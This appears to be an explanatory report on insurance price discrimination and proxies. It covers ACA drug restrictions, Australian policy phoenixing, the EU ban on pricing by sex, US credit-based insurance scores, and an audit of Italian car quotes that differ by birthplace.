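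Insurers restricted even cheap and generic drugs when the people who took them were unprofitable for other reasons, such as hospital costs that the formula did not fully cover. In those cases the drug was a proxy for the patient's total cost. High drug prices and efforts to steer patients towards cheaper alternatives therefore do not fully explain the restrictions. The restrictions were strongest for the most popular drugs in an unprofitable class, which patients would be most likely to look up.

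If only one insurer offered better cover for these drugs, it would attract the patients on whom it lost the most money. Geruso and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern to a market failure that no single company can correct. Better risk-adjustment formulas can reduce the problem. From 2018 the government added some prescription drugs to its formula, including those for multiple sclerosis, so insurers may no longer lose money on the same patients as in 2015.

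Machine learning is well suited to finding any remaining gaps. *Computational health economics for identification of unprofitable health care enrollees* reports that a combination of machine-learning methods could use drug data to find signals of unprofitability that risk adjustment had missed. An insurer could therefore find such patients by algorithm, but this does not establish that insurers did so. Actuaries using spreadsheets could equally have produced the pattern in the 2015 drug lists.

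### Plans outside the rule

The four-factor rule does not apply to some health cover, such as short-term plans, which Congress left outside the ACA's definition of individual health insurance. These plans are meant to fill gaps in cover, for example between jobs, and insurers can generally refuse applicants or charge them more because of their medical history. From 2018, the federal government allowed the plans to last almost a year, or up to three years with renewals. In 2024 it cut the maximum for new plans to four months, but in August 2025 it announced that enforcing the shorter limit would not be a priority.

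Small employers can sometimes avoid the ACA's rating rule by setting money aside and paying for their staff's care directly, because the ACA's reforms do not always apply to employers that do this (Congressional Research Service, 2014). A small firm can rarely afford to do so alone, since one case of cancer could cost more than its annual profit, so it buys stop-loss insurance, which pays claims above an agreed amount. In a level-funded plan, the firm makes a fixed monthly payment that covers expected claims, administration and the stop-loss premium, and it may get some money back if claims are low. This looks much like ordinary insurance to the firm, but the ACA's rating rule does not apply to the stop-loss insurer, which can base its price on the health of the staff.

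Level-funded plans therefore allow the cream skimming described in the first section. If a firm pays the community-rated price of 5,000 a year per employee but each employee's care costs only 2,000, a level-funded plan can attract the firm by charging 2,500. If someone at the firm later falls seriously ill, the firm can return to the community-rated market, where insurers must accept it. An employer is not allowed to charge a sick employee a higher contribution than a healthy one, so the firm and its staff as a group bear the extra cost of poor health.

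Stop-loss insurers need to predict a group's claims, often without a long claims history, which has created a market for risk scores. Milliman, an actuarial firm, has sold scores based on prescription records, and Verikai, a data company, has marketed scores that also use consumer and behavioural data. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission brought cases against Milliman and another company, Ingenix, over reports on people's prescriptions that they had sold to insurers for assessing applications for individual health cover.

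The evidence on consumer data is weaker. In July 2018 Marshall Allen reported for ProPublica and NPR that health insurers and data brokers were gathering details such as people's education, net worth, marital status, television habits and online orders. One broker, LexisNexis, used 442 non-medical characteristics to predict a person's medical costs. Insurers told Allen they used such data to find customers who needed care, and the brokers said nobody should use it to set prices. The investigation documented that companies traded the data and could predict costs from it, but did not identify a premium that an insurer had set using it.

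Using such a score to set an individual ACA premium would break the law, because consumer habits are not among the four permitted factors. The federal rating rule does not prohibit using one in stop-loss underwriting, and vendors sell scores for that purpose, so an effect on prices is more likely there than in the cases Allen investigated. But the sale of a score does not establish how much weight an underwriter gave to consumer data, or how much more any employer paid because of it.

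### Closing a policy and selling it again

Private health insurers in Australia can charge people different prices under community rating without using data about them. The Actuaries Institute's *Gold health insurance* explains that these insurers are meant to charge everyone the same for a policy, whatever their age or sex. They need the health minister's approval to raise the premium of an existing policy, but not to set the premium of a new one. Some have therefore closed a policy to new customers and opened a nearly identical one at a higher price, a practice known as product phoenixing.

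In February 2025, shortly after the minister announced that year's approved premium increases, the insurer HCF closed its "Premium Gold" policy to new members and replaced it with "Optimal Gold". The new policy was almost identical but cost 34.6 per cent more, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Health Legislation Amendment (Improving Choice and Transparency for Private Health Consumers) Bill* (2026), which analyses the government's plan to stop this practice. Gold is the highest tier of hospital cover and the only one that must include treatments such as obstetrics and inpatient mental health care.

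The consumer group CHOICE compared the Gold policies that five insurers sold to new customers in January 2021 and April 2026, and found that prices had risen by between 75 and 147 per cent. An earlier CHOICE comparison found a rise of about 58 per cent over five years, while the minister had approved increases averaging 16 per cent. The gap between those two figures overstates the effect of phoenixing, because the 16 per cent covers all types of policy and Gold has become more expensive to provide. In the April 2026 round, when insurers sought increases for existing policies through the normal process, premiums rose by an average of 7.7 per cent for Gold and 4.41 per cent across the whole market, according to Insurance Business' *Bupa's reform push lands in a PHI market under structural stress*.

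Costs have risen because many people have moved to cheaper tiers and those who remain in Gold are more likely to need expensive treatment. Gold's share of people with hospital cover fell from 39.0 per cent in December 2020 to 28.5 per cent in September 2025. Insurers say phoenixing spares long-standing Gold customers larger increases, according to the Actuaries Institute's *Product cycling in private health insurance*.

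Whether phoenixing counts as price discrimination depends on how much new customers cost to insure. Someone who buys Gold because they are planning a pregnancy will probably claim more in the first years than a member who joined long ago, and part of the higher price may reflect this. Community rating forbids insurers from charging that person more than others on the same policy, but insurers can separate recent buyers from earlier ones by opening a second policy. The published figures are not enough to calculate how much of the price increase exceeds the difference in cost.

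Australian health insurers need permission to raise prices for existing members but not for new customers, so they have charged new customers more. This is the reverse of the pattern in Medicare Part D and of price walking in car and home insurance, where loyal customers pay more.

The government's bill, introduced in February 2026, would require insurers to get the minister's approval for premiums on new policies and on existing policies whose cover they reduce. The department decided against an outright ban on phoenixing because insurers could design new policies to fall just outside any narrow definition. In the annual round, the minister would have to approve a premium unless it was contrary to the public interest. Outside the round, the insurer would have to satisfy the minister that the premium was in the public interest. Insurers could still close loss-making policies at any time.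 A Senate committee recommended in April that Parliament pass the bill. The House of Representatives was still debating it on 25 June 2026, the date of Smith's speech *Improving Choice and Transparency for Private Health Consumers* (2026).

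## The European ban on pricing by sex

Unlike the ACA, which lists the few rating factors that insurers may use, the European Union's rule forbids one factor, sex, and leaves insurers free to use most others. Economists warn that under such a ban insurers may replace the banned factor with proxies, and that customers whose premiums now exceed their expected claims may leave. Sex clearly predicted claims, and insurers across the EU had to stop using it to set premiums when the ban took full effect in December 2012. Several studies have since tested both predictions.

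### The Test-Achats case

A 2004 EU directive on equal treatment in goods and services required insurers to charge women and men the same premiums on contracts made after 21 December 2007. Article 5(2) let member states opt out. According to *CJEU* (2011), a case summary by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, states that opted out in time could permit different premiums if relevant and accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor.

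Belgium used this exception. *Injustice by generalization*, a commentary on the case, says that two Belgian men, van Vugt and Basselier, objected to paying more for life insurance than women of the same age. Together with the consumer association Test-Achats, they challenged the Belgian law in the country's Constitutional Court, which asked the EU's highest court whether the exception was valid.

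On 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exception in an EU directive that let insurers charge women and men different premiums. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had doubted whether women and men were in comparable situations, since their risks may differ. The court answered that the directive treated them as comparable, because its purpose was to introduce unisex premiums. An exception with no end date could prevent that indefinitely, so it was incompatible with the articles on sex equality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court did not need to decide whether the insurers' statistics were right. It gave insurers until 21 December 2012 to adapt.

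From that date insurers had to charge unisex premiums on new contracts, but people could keep their older policies. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, could still use sex in setting their own prices, according to the lawyer Grennan's (2012) slides for Irish actuaries.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) still allow factors correlated with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". Grennan contrasted a high-performance engine, which clearly qualifies, with nursing, which might justify a lower premium or might only be a proxy for sex. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) reads the guidelines as permitting proxies as substitutes for sex. That seems to go further than the wording, since a factor that predicts claims only by revealing sex is hardly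 a risk factor in its own right. But the guidelines set no statistical test, so insurers have no official method for distinguishing true risk factors from proxies for sex.

### What happened to car premiums

After the judgment, an AA Insurance director told The Independent that young women in Britain had typically paid up to 50 per cent less for car insurance than men. Uswitch's *One month on from EU gender ruling and young women pay the price* (2013) reported that the average difference between men's and women's premiums fell from 14 to 2 per cent within a month of the ban, and that premiums for women aged 17 and 18 rose by 50 per cent.

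Other estimates were lower. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reported that premiums rose 22.1 per cent, or £231, for women aged 17 to 19, which implies a rise from about £1,045 to £1,276. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* cited an AA index in which premiums rose about 12 per cent for women aged 17 to 22 and stayed almost the same for men of that age.

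Differences in age bands explain some of the spread. None of these comparisons includes a group of drivers unaffected by the ban, and British premiums were generally falling at the time. But a general fall cannot explain why young women's premiums rose while young men's stayed level. The remaining 2 per cent difference is weak evidence of whether insurers used proxies for sex, because men may drive more powerful cars or cover longer distances.

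### Whether occupation replaced sex

Occupation could easily stand in for sex in pricing because one sex dominates many jobs. Suppose young women cost a car insurer 600 a year and young men 1,000, whatever their job. Suppose also that women make up 90 per cent of nurses and 10 per cent of civil engineers. An insurer that prices by occupation alone would charge nurses 640 and engineers 960, a difference of 320, compared with 400 between women and men when it prices by sex. In a job with equal numbers of women and men, everyone would pay 800. The effect on the average woman's premium therefore depends on how many women work in jobs with few men.

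Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, looked for this pattern in British car insurance in 2015 by comparing premiums for male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (Staab, Stalla-Bourdillon and Carmichael, 2016) reports his figures as premiums 13 per cent above average for the male-dominated occupations and 10 per cent below average for the female-dominated ones. Press coverage presented the same figures as changes since 2011.

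A gap between engineers' and nurses' premiums may have existed long before the ban and may reflect how much, or at what hours, they drive. It would be better evidence that insurers were using occupation as a substitute for sex if it opened after the ban, especially if it was widest among young drivers, whose premiums had depended most on sex.

According to Actuarial Post, the credit rating agency Fitch disputed that occupation was a proxy for sex, arguing that a person's job reveals driving habits. Fitch cited a 2011 survey in which harbour pilots, who are mostly men, got lower quotes than nurses, and owners of mobile discos, who drive late at night, got the highest. The survey shows that occupation can matter for reasons other than sex, but not what insurers did after the ban, because in 2011 they could still use sex directly and needed no substitute. Settling whether occupation was a proxy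 would require claims data for women and men in the same occupation.

### How well ordinary rating factors stand in for sex

*How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) estimated how far a car insurer's existing rating factors could replace sex in setting premiums. It used one German insurer's liability policies from 2011, before the ban, covering about 24,600 men and 13,100 women who were the only drivers of their cars. There were too few claims to rebuild the insurer's cost model, so the paper inferred the charge for each characteristic from the premiums. A woman aged 21 to 25 paid 129 euros a year less than a man with otherwise the same characteristics. Between 26 and 65 they paid roughly the same, and at 71 to 75 the woman paid 37 euros more.

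The researchers then calculated unisex premiums in two ways, by simply omitting sex and by applying Pope and Sydnor's correction for proxy effects. The two methods gave almost identical premiums for middle-aged drivers but different ones for young and old drivers, with the largest difference for young women.

Engine power was the closest proxy for sex among drivers aged 21 to 25, with men's cars averaging 78 kilowatts and women's 59, but even there the correlation was only 0.31. In the simplest version of the model, dropping sex raised the annual charge per kilowatt from 29.4 to just 30.6 cents. A stronger, simulated proxy, which had a correlation of 0.6 with the banned factor, restored about 30 per cent of the price difference that the correction had removed.

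This is a forecast from one company's old prices, and it assumes that the insurer would keep its existing pricing factors. The study did not analyse occupation, so it cannot settle the dispute over McDonald's findings. The study also found that an insurer could easily strengthen the proxy effect by letting the charge for engine power or mileage vary with age.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (2023), leaving sex out of the models barely reduced the association between predicted claims and sex. One reason was that policies with a second driver had different premiums, and men and women differed in how often they had one. This seems to conflict with the German study, but the association also includes differences that the guidelines allow, such as those due to a true risk factor that is more common among men. The German study separates these from proxy effects,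 which is why its estimate of substitution is smaller.

*Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) compares Italian car insurance quotes for pairs of invented drivers who differ in a single attribute, such as sex. A price difference between a man and a woman who are otherwise identical would show that the insurer still uses sex directly. The method cannot detect a proxy for sex, because both drivers have the same car, mileage and address.

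Together, the car insurance studies make it likely that insurers partly replaced sex with proxies for it when pricing young drivers' policies, but they do not show that insurers adopted new proxies because of the ban.

### Who chose private health insurance in Germany

The prediction that low-risk customers leave is easier to test where they have an alternative, as in Germany. Most Germans belong to a public health insurance system in which contributions depend on income and have never depended on sex. About 10 per cent have private cover, with premiums based on individual risk. Private cover is open only to civil servants, the self-employed, employees with high incomes and "mini-jobbers", who do low-paid part-time work. Women use more health care than men on average, so the ban made private cover less attractive to men and more attractive to women, while the public system's prices did not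 change.

*The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection* (Huang and Salm, 2020) uses 2004 to 2015 data from a representative German survey that interviews the same people every year. It compares how often women and men aged 26 to 54 moved from public to private cover before and after the ban. Only about 1.2 per cent of men and 0.6 per cent of women move each year. Before the ban, women were 0.7 percentage points less likely to move than otherwise similar men. In 2013 and 2014 this difference narrowed by 0.4 points, and among the self-employed and mini-jobbers it disappeared. The study found no significant effect among civil servants, whose employers subsidise private cover heavily, but it had only 630 observations for them.

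The difference between men and women narrowed because fewer men joined private insurance, while the number of women joining did not increase. Men's private premiums rose sharply, and women's stayed level or increased. After adjustment for other characteristics, women's premiums fell by 5.8 per cent relative to men's.

This fits the prediction, since the group with lower costs became less willing to buy. The ban did not significantly change the difference between men's and women's rates of leaving private cover, though the law makes returning to the public system difficult. The men who stayed away from private insurers remained insured in the public system. Because they tended to be healthy and well paid, Huang and Salm conclude that the public system gained from the ban and the private one lost.

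The size of the effect is uncertain. The difference between women and men had also narrowed by 0.5 points in 2010, before the judgment, although that estimate was less precise and the difference returned in the next two years. The evidence on premiums is even weaker, because the survey did not record what each plan covered and had no premium data for 2013. Huang and Salm found no significant change in doctor visits. Such a change would have been more direct evidence that the mix of patients had shifted.

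Car owners are less free to opt out of unisex pricing, because liability cover is compulsory and the ban applies to every insurer in the EU. A young woman who finds the premium too high can avoid it only by giving up her car or driving someone else's.

### Who gained, who lost and whether it was fair

In the example where young women cost 600 and young men 1,000, a unisex premium of 800 makes each woman pay 200 more and each man 200 less, if their numbers are equal. Which sex gains depends on the product. Because women live longer, they had paid less for life insurance, so a unisex price favours men such as the two Belgian claimants. Women had also received smaller monthly payments from annuities, which pay an income until death, so a unisex rate favours them. Men lost in private health insurance. Older women could gain in car insurance, where the German insurer had charged them more than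 men.

The gains and losses may not cancel out. *Gender in insurance market*, an analysis of the ban by the economic consultancy Oxera, predicted that unisex prices would exceed the average of the old ones. One reason is that an insurer cannot be sure what share of its customers will be men. If men are 60 per cent of the young drivers, average claims are 840, and a premium of 800 loses an average of 40 on each policy. A cautious insurer would add a margin, though competition should reduce it once the mix is known.

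Insurers can also change the product to attract whichever sex is cheaper to insure. Hurley (2013) describes how Irish Life changed some life policies to pay 5,000 euros if the customer developed one of five conditions during pregnancy. Only women can receive this payment, so it might attract young women, who rarely die during the policy and so are cheap to insure at a unisex price. For annuities, *Redistribution by Insurance Market Regulation* calculates that letting insurers offer a choice of contracts may halve the transfer from men to women, compared with requiring everyone to buy the same one.

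Insurers objected that a ban forces one group to subsidise another. The Association of British Insurers (ABI, 2010) argued that risk-based pricing was key to an efficient market and that consumers would ultimately bear the cost of a ban. AA Insurance's director said that basing car premiums on risk was "by definition fair", though incompatible with equality between the sexes.

The ban creates a subsidy, as insurers say, but pricing by sex also leaves large subsidies in place. Suppose half of young men cost insurers 500 each and the other half 1,500. Before the ban, the careful half paid 1,000, twice what they cost. At the unisex premium of 800 they still overpay, but by less, while careful young women overpay by more than before. Overall, premiums match claims less closely than they did. By the court's reasoning, that loss is acceptable, because under the directive the average claims of a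 person's sex do not justify treating that person differently. Public opinion leans the same way, according to a survey in five European countries that Aseervatham and colleagues cite. Respondents generally accepted that premiums should vary, but sex and age were the factors they accepted least.

Better data on driving would ease the conflict, because a device that records speed and braking lets an insurer charge careful drivers less whatever their sex.

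## Credit history as a factor in car and home insurance

Since the 1990s, US insurers have based car and home insurance prices partly on customers' credit history, which has no evident connection with driving or looking after a house. About 95 per cent of car insurers use credit history where the law allows, according to *Does Credit Score Affect Car Insurance?*, a page published by GEICO, a large US car insurer.

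### How insurers build the score

A credit-based insurance score condenses a person's credit history into a number that predicts insurance claims. A lender's score draws on much the same records but predicts whether the person will repay a loan. The Federal Trade Commission's report to Congress, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), lists the usual inputs, which include late payments, bankruptcies, how close the person is to the credit limit, recent applications for credit and the age of the accounts.

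The developer takes a sample of past policies, matches customers' credit records at the start of the policy period with the claims that followed, and fits a model that predicts claims from credit records. Most models predict the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Suppose customers with several late payments claim 80 cents for every dollar of premium, and customers with none claim 60 cents. Premiums already reflect age and driving record, so the difference is what credit history adds to those factors in predicting claims. The insurer can use the resulting score to assign a customer to a risk pool or to adjust the premium afterwards.

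Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, introduced an insurance score for homes in 1993 and one for cars in 1995. Cream skimming then helped spread the use of such scores. Progressive, a car insurer with unusually good predictions, won low-risk drivers whom its rivals were overcharging, and many of them responded by adopting scores too.

### What a poor score costs a careful driver

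The Consumer Federation of America (2023), an advocacy group that campaigns for limits on these scores, found that drivers with clean records who bought only the cover their state requires paid an average of $470 a year with excellent credit, $701 with fair credit and $1,012 with poor credit. For full cover in June 2026, the comparison site LendingTree found that the average premium for a 30-year-old man with a clean record was $2,277 with good credit and $3,831 with poor credit. Insurify, another comparison site, puts the national gap for full cover at only 40 per cent in *Drivers With Bad Credit Pay 40% More for Car Insurance*.

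These gaps of 115, 68 and 40 per cent differ partly because the sources compare different types of cover and define good credit differently. Comparison sites also have an interest in persuading people to shop around. Averages of advertised rates may overstate what drivers with poor credit pay, since they can look for an insurer that gives the score less weight.

The evidence for home insurance is better because it comes from policies that people bought. In *Pricing Protection* (2026), Blonz, Hossain and colleagues linked 70 million policies to mortgage records and estimates of each property's disaster risk. In 2024, homeowners in the bottom fifth for credit scores paid about $550 a year (24 per cent) more than those in the top fifth for the same cover. Differences in disaster risk did not explain the gap. Across all years from 2015 to 2024, moving from the top to the bottom fifth for credit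 raised premiums by about as much as moving from the lowest to the highest fifth for disaster risk.

### The Federal Trade Commission's 2007 study

The FTC's report remains a central source on whether the scores act as a proxy for ethnicity, though its data are about 25 years old. Five insurers with 27 per cent of the car insurance market supplied data on policies from July 2000 to June 2001, which they had already provided for an industry-commissioned study. The FTC added data on race and ethnicity from Social Security records and on neighbourhood income from the census.

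It then divided customers into ten equal groups by score. The lowest-scoring group cost insurers 1.7 times as much in property damage claims as the highest-scoring group, after allowing for age, driving history and other standard factors. The lowest-scoring customers claimed more often, but their average claim was about the same size. Even this group made only 12 collision claims a year for every 100 insured cars, so most of its drivers made no such claim in a given year.

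Scores differed sharply between ethnic groups. Among African Americans, 26 per cent were in the lowest-scoring tenth of customers and 3 per cent in the highest. For Hispanic customers the figures were 19 and 5 per cent. Non-Hispanic white and Asian customers were spread fairly evenly across the range of scores. Neighbourhood income, age and sex explained only a small part of these differences. Adding scores to the model raised the predicted claims of African Americans by 10 per cent on average and those of Hispanic customers by 4.2 per cent. It lowered them by 1.6 per cent for white customers and 4.9 per cent for Asian customers.

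The FTC measured the proxy effect with a correction much like Pope and Sydnor's, using ethnicity and neighbourhood income as the omitted variables. The correction reduced the increase for African Americans from 10 to 8.9 per cent and the increase for Hispanic customers from 4.2 to 3.5 per cent. Scores acting as a proxy therefore accounted for about a ninth of the first increase and a sixth of the second.

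The proxy effect varied with the type of cover, and there was none for property damage. For collision cover, the lowest-scoring tenth cost 2.03 times as much as the highest before the correction and 1.93 times as much after it. The ratio fell most, from 1.95 to 1.74, for comprehensive cover, which includes theft, but the FTC warned that it had no good measure of local theft risk.

Credit-based scores could therefore have a substantial disparate impact with little proxy discrimination, similar to the pattern in Lindholm and colleagues' car insurance data. The FTC also tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well but differed less between ethnic groups.

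Consumer and civil rights groups rejected the report. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), they complained that the FTC had endorsed scores without explaining why they predict claims, and argued that the same reasoning would let insurers price on any characteristic, "such as hair color". The FTC had conceded that it could not explain the link. The report is also limited because it calculated changes in predicted claims rather than premiums, as insurers had set many of the premiums in its data without using scores. Later work by Blonz and colleagues measures actual premiums, but only for home insurance.

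### Why scores predict claims

Insurers and score developers usually argue that people who manage money carefully also drive carefully and look after their property. Another explanation is that people without savings claim for small losses that others would pay for themselves. On this view, a low score predicts that someone will claim after an accident but is a poor predictor of whether they will have one. Drivers with low scores may also spend less on maintenance or drive more miles, for example because more people share the car.

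The FTC could test only the last of these explanations, poor maintenance. If that were the main reason, scores should matter much less for new cars. Among owners of the oldest cars, the lowest-scoring customers cost insurers 1.81 times as much as the highest-scoring. Among owners of the newest cars, the ratio was 1.68, so maintenance can explain only a little of the difference.

The property damage figures also make it unlikely that a lack of savings is the whole explanation. This cover pays for damage to other people's property, so the other driver usually starts the claim, yet low-scoring customers still cost insurers much more. Savings could play some part, because a driver who has them may pay the other driver directly instead of involving the insurer.

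The evidence from home insurance is more favourable to the savings explanation. Blonz and colleagues found that claims were more common in areas with lower average credit scores. Homeowners with low scores also paid more for each dollar of predicted disaster damage, which suggests that insurers expected them to claim more often for the same damage. The premium gap persisted among new homes, which need less maintenance. But the researchers had no claims data for individual policies, so they could not observe whether owners with the same damage behaved differently.

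### Why lawmakers wanted an explanation

By the late 1990s, most state regulators accepted that credit scores predicted claims. The usual legal standard is whether price differences reflect expected costs, but the dispute continued even though scores appeared to meet it. Kiviat (2019), in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, used records of hearings and other policy debates to examine why. Lawmakers wanted to know whether people with low scores deserved to pay more, which could not be determined from a correlation. Many would accept a surcharge for carelessness, but fewer would accept one for having a low income.

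Lawmakers also asked why people had low scores. Some scoring models penalised customers when a lender had failed to report how much they owed. Others gave low scores to people who paid cash and had never borrowed, habits that several lawmakers considered virtuous. An actuary at a Florida hearing replied that no rating factor could pass a causal test, since even past accidents do not cause future ones. This is a fair point about prediction, but past accidents may at least reveal how someone drives, and lawmakers could see why that should affect the price.

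Showing that credit history reflects a real cause of claims would not end the dispute over its use. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* gives credit scoring as an example of a factor that people may still object to because using it entrenches existing inequality. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, a national survey by Kiviat, Americans judged some types of data much fairer than others even when told that all of them predicted claims.

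### What happened when Washington removed scores

Insurers reply that without scores, low-risk customers would subsidise high-risk ones. In the FTC's data, using scores lowered predicted claims for 59 per cent of customers and raised them for 41 per cent, so a ban could well raise premiums for the majority, though it need not raise the total insurers collect. Suppose an insurer multiplies a base premium of 1,000 by 0.8 for the 60 per cent of customers with good scores and by 1.3 for the rest. The average premium is 1,000, so the insurer could charge everyone that amount without scores and collect the same total. Customers with good scores would pay 25 per cent more and the others 23 per cent less.

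In 2021, Washington State's insurance commissioner issued an emergency rule against credit scoring in car, home and renters' insurance, arguing that pandemic relief for borrowers had made credit histories unreliable. Insurers could replace the score with a "neutral factor" that kept their total premiums constant. The commissioner expected as many premiums to rise as to fall, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Emergency order regarding credit scoring* (2021). An insurers' association predicted double-digit increases for more than a million people, according to Policygenius' *Insurance companies just got banned from using credit scores in this state*.

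The rule took effect in June, and in October a judge overturned it because the commissioner had not justified using emergency powers. A second attempt through the normal procedure failed in court in August 2022. Blonz and colleagues used this brief ban to compare what homeowners paid before, during and after it. Homeowners with low credit scores paid about $175 a year less under the ban, and those with high scores paid about $100 more. The ban removed about 70 per cent of the gap between them, but the gap quickly returned when insurers could use scores again. The researchers found no effect on how much cover people bought or on missed mortgage payments.

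*Washington Commissioner Wants Credit Scoring Studied* (2025), an article by PIA Western Alliance, a trade group for insurance agents, quotes an industry representative who said premiums "shot up" during the ban. For home insurance, this was true only for customers with good credit. The study does not cover car insurance, and a few months was too little time for insurers to develop new proxies for credit.

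In California, Massachusetts and Maryland, which have had longer bans on credit scoring in home insurance, the gap between the lowest and highest fifths averaged about $170 a year, compared with $382 elsewhere. Some of the remaining gap may reflect past claims, which insurers can still use, and some may reflect proxies for credit, but the study cannot separate the two.

Insurers also argue that scores make them willing to cover risky drivers they would otherwise refuse. The FTC received no data to support this. Between 1996 and 2003, the share of drivers who relied on state-run schemes of last resort changed in nearly the same way in states with and without scoring.

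### Bans and limits in 2026

Most states limit credit scoring without banning it. By June 2006, 48 states had acted, many following a 2002 model act from NCOIL, an association of state lawmakers. The model act bars insurers from refusing a customer or raising a premium solely because of credit information, and requires them to file their scoring models with the regulator. A later version lists exceptions for people whose credit suffered because of events such as serious illness, divorce, job loss or military deployment. These exceptions help only customers who can show that such an event hurt their credit, so they do little about differences in scores that result from low income or past discrimination.

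Bans are rarer, and attempts to pass them have often failed. In 2006, Oregon's voters rejected a ban that polls had suggested they would approve, after insurers spent $5 million on a campaign that stressed the cost to people with good credit. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts ban the use of credit scores in setting car premiums. Insurify also lists Michigan, while GEICO lists New York. But New York probably had no ban in March 2026, because Insurance Business' *New York proposes credit score ban, zip code limits in auto insurance* describes a bill introduced that month to create one.

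Other proposals had made little progress. A Louisiana bill to ban credit information and postcodes in car insurance was still before a Senate committee in June 2026, according to the Louisiana State Legislature's *SB267* (2026). Washington State's Senate passed a bill in 2025 that would only have ordered a study of credit scoring. FastDemocracy's *SB 5589* (2025) records that the House did not pass the bill and that in January 2026 it went into the Senate's "X" file, for bills not expected to advance.

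### Measured driving as a replacement

Telematics, the recording of driving by a device in the car or a phone, could give insurers a more direct measure of risk than credit history. It can track speed, hard braking, sharp turns, distance and the time of day. Kiviat notes that regulators have raised few objections, because most people accept that dangerous drivers should pay more. Telematics would also measure mileage, which is one of the proposed reasons why credit scores predict claims.

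Driving data can still contain proxies. A surcharge for driving at night falls on people who work night shifts, even if they drive carefully. Frequent braking may partly reflect living in a crowded city. A record of routes could reveal a driver's neighbourhood, and with it their income or ethnicity. Some surcharges based on this data may also reflect real differences in risk.

Even when tracking is voluntary, it can raise prices for drivers who refuse it only to protect their privacy. If careful drivers are the most willing to accept tracking, those who refuse will cost more to insure on average, and insurers will have reason to charge them all more.

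California's Assembly Bill 311 would let car insurers use telematics to set premiums for drivers who agree to it. Insurers could use the data only to price car insurance and would have to meet consent and privacy requirements (Insurance Journal, *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature*, 2026). The bill's author argues that it would encourage safer driving. The state's insurance department and consumer advocates oppose it, citing concerns about privacy, transparency and bias. On 9 July 2026 the bill was before the state Senate's privacy committee. California already keeps credit scores out of car premiums, so telematics would be an additional rating factor there rather than a replacement for the score.

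## Car insurance quotes that change with birthplace or house number

The FTC measured the effect of credit scores using records from five insurers. Researchers without such records can request quotes for invented customers to find out whether a characteristic changes the price. Researchers who did this in Italy found that car insurers quoted higher prices for drivers born in Naples or Ghana than for otherwise identical drivers born in Milan.

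### Changing one answer on the form

In a matched-profile audit, a researcher completes the quote form twice, changing only one answer. Suppose an insurer quotes 500 euros for a 32-year-old man born in Milan, and 560 if the form says he was born in Naples. Birthplace may explain the difference, but the insurer could also have changed its prices between the two requests or been testing different prices on different visitors. The researcher therefore also submits some forms twice without changing anything. If these control pairs nearly always get the same price, birthplace is the only plausible explanation for the difference.

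Researchers can learn little about other drivers from one pair of quotes, since an insurer may apply a surcharge only at certain ages or in certain cities. They can repeat the comparison for every combination of the other answers on the quote form, which statisticians call a full factorial design.

Because the researcher controls every answer on the form, a consistent difference in quotes is strong evidence that the changed answer affects the price. The researcher cannot tell the insurer's reason from the quotes. It could be claims data, prejudice or an old price list that nobody has revised. The researcher also cannot tell how many people pay the surcharge, because the mix of invented profiles does not match the mix of real customers.

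### Citizenship and birthplace in Italian premiums

Italian insurers once openly used nationality to set prices. In 2010 a Tunisian man who had lived in Italy for 16 years sued the insurer Genialloyd, according to Cronache di ordinario razzismo, an Italian website that documents racism. The company had quoted him 597 euros to insure a truck, then added 170 euros when it noticed his nationality. It first argued that some countries outside the EU have more road accidents than Italy or the European average, but that is weak evidence about the driving of someone who has lived in Italy for 16 years. Genialloyd settled the case by removing citizenship from its pricing. Another insurer, Admiral, also agreed in a settlement to stop pricing by nationality in Italy, the website reported.

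*Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris, Mishler and colleagues, 2021) describes the official investigation that followed. IVASS, the Italian insurance regulator, found that a quarter of the insurers it sampled used nationality as a risk factor. One company said it used birthplace as a proxy for the country where a driver got their licence, since people who learn under different traffic rules may be riskier. In 2012 the national anti-discrimination office recommended that insurers charge Italians and foreigners the same, all else being equal.

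Some insurers continued to charge more to people born in certain countries. According to Cronache di ordinario razzismo, IVASS wrote to the industry in November 2014 calling the practice highly discriminatory and inviting insurers to stop taking country of birth into account. The letter was not binding, and it did not cover price differences between people born in different Italian cities.

### What 2,160 invented drivers were quoted

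Fabris and colleagues tested whether birthplace and sex still affected prices. In July 2020 they collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies on a popular comparison site. They used 2,160 driver profiles, which combined two sexes, six birthplaces, three ages, three cities of residence, two cars, two annual mileages and six claims histories, but excluded 18-year-olds with the more powerful car because they are not allowed to drive it. They requested quotes for the twelve combinations of sex and birthplace one after another, in random order, so that gradual price changes would not distort the comparison.

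For each profile, they recorded the cheapest quote and the average of the five cheapest. The table shows how these changed, in euros.

| Change in the profile | Cheapest quote: median change | Five cheapest: median change | Five cheapest: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome instead of Milan | +10 | +7 | +240 |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | +27 | +53 | +331 |
| Born in Romania instead of Milan | +17 | +39 | +225 |
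| Born in Ghana instead of Milan | +57 | +84 | +521 |
| Born in Laos instead of Milan | +56 | +78 | +437 |
| Woman instead of man | 0 | 0 | +187 |

When the researchers repeated a request unchanged, the average of the five cheapest quotes stayed within five euros 89 per cent of the time. When they changed the birthplace, it stayed within that range less than 10 per cent of the time.

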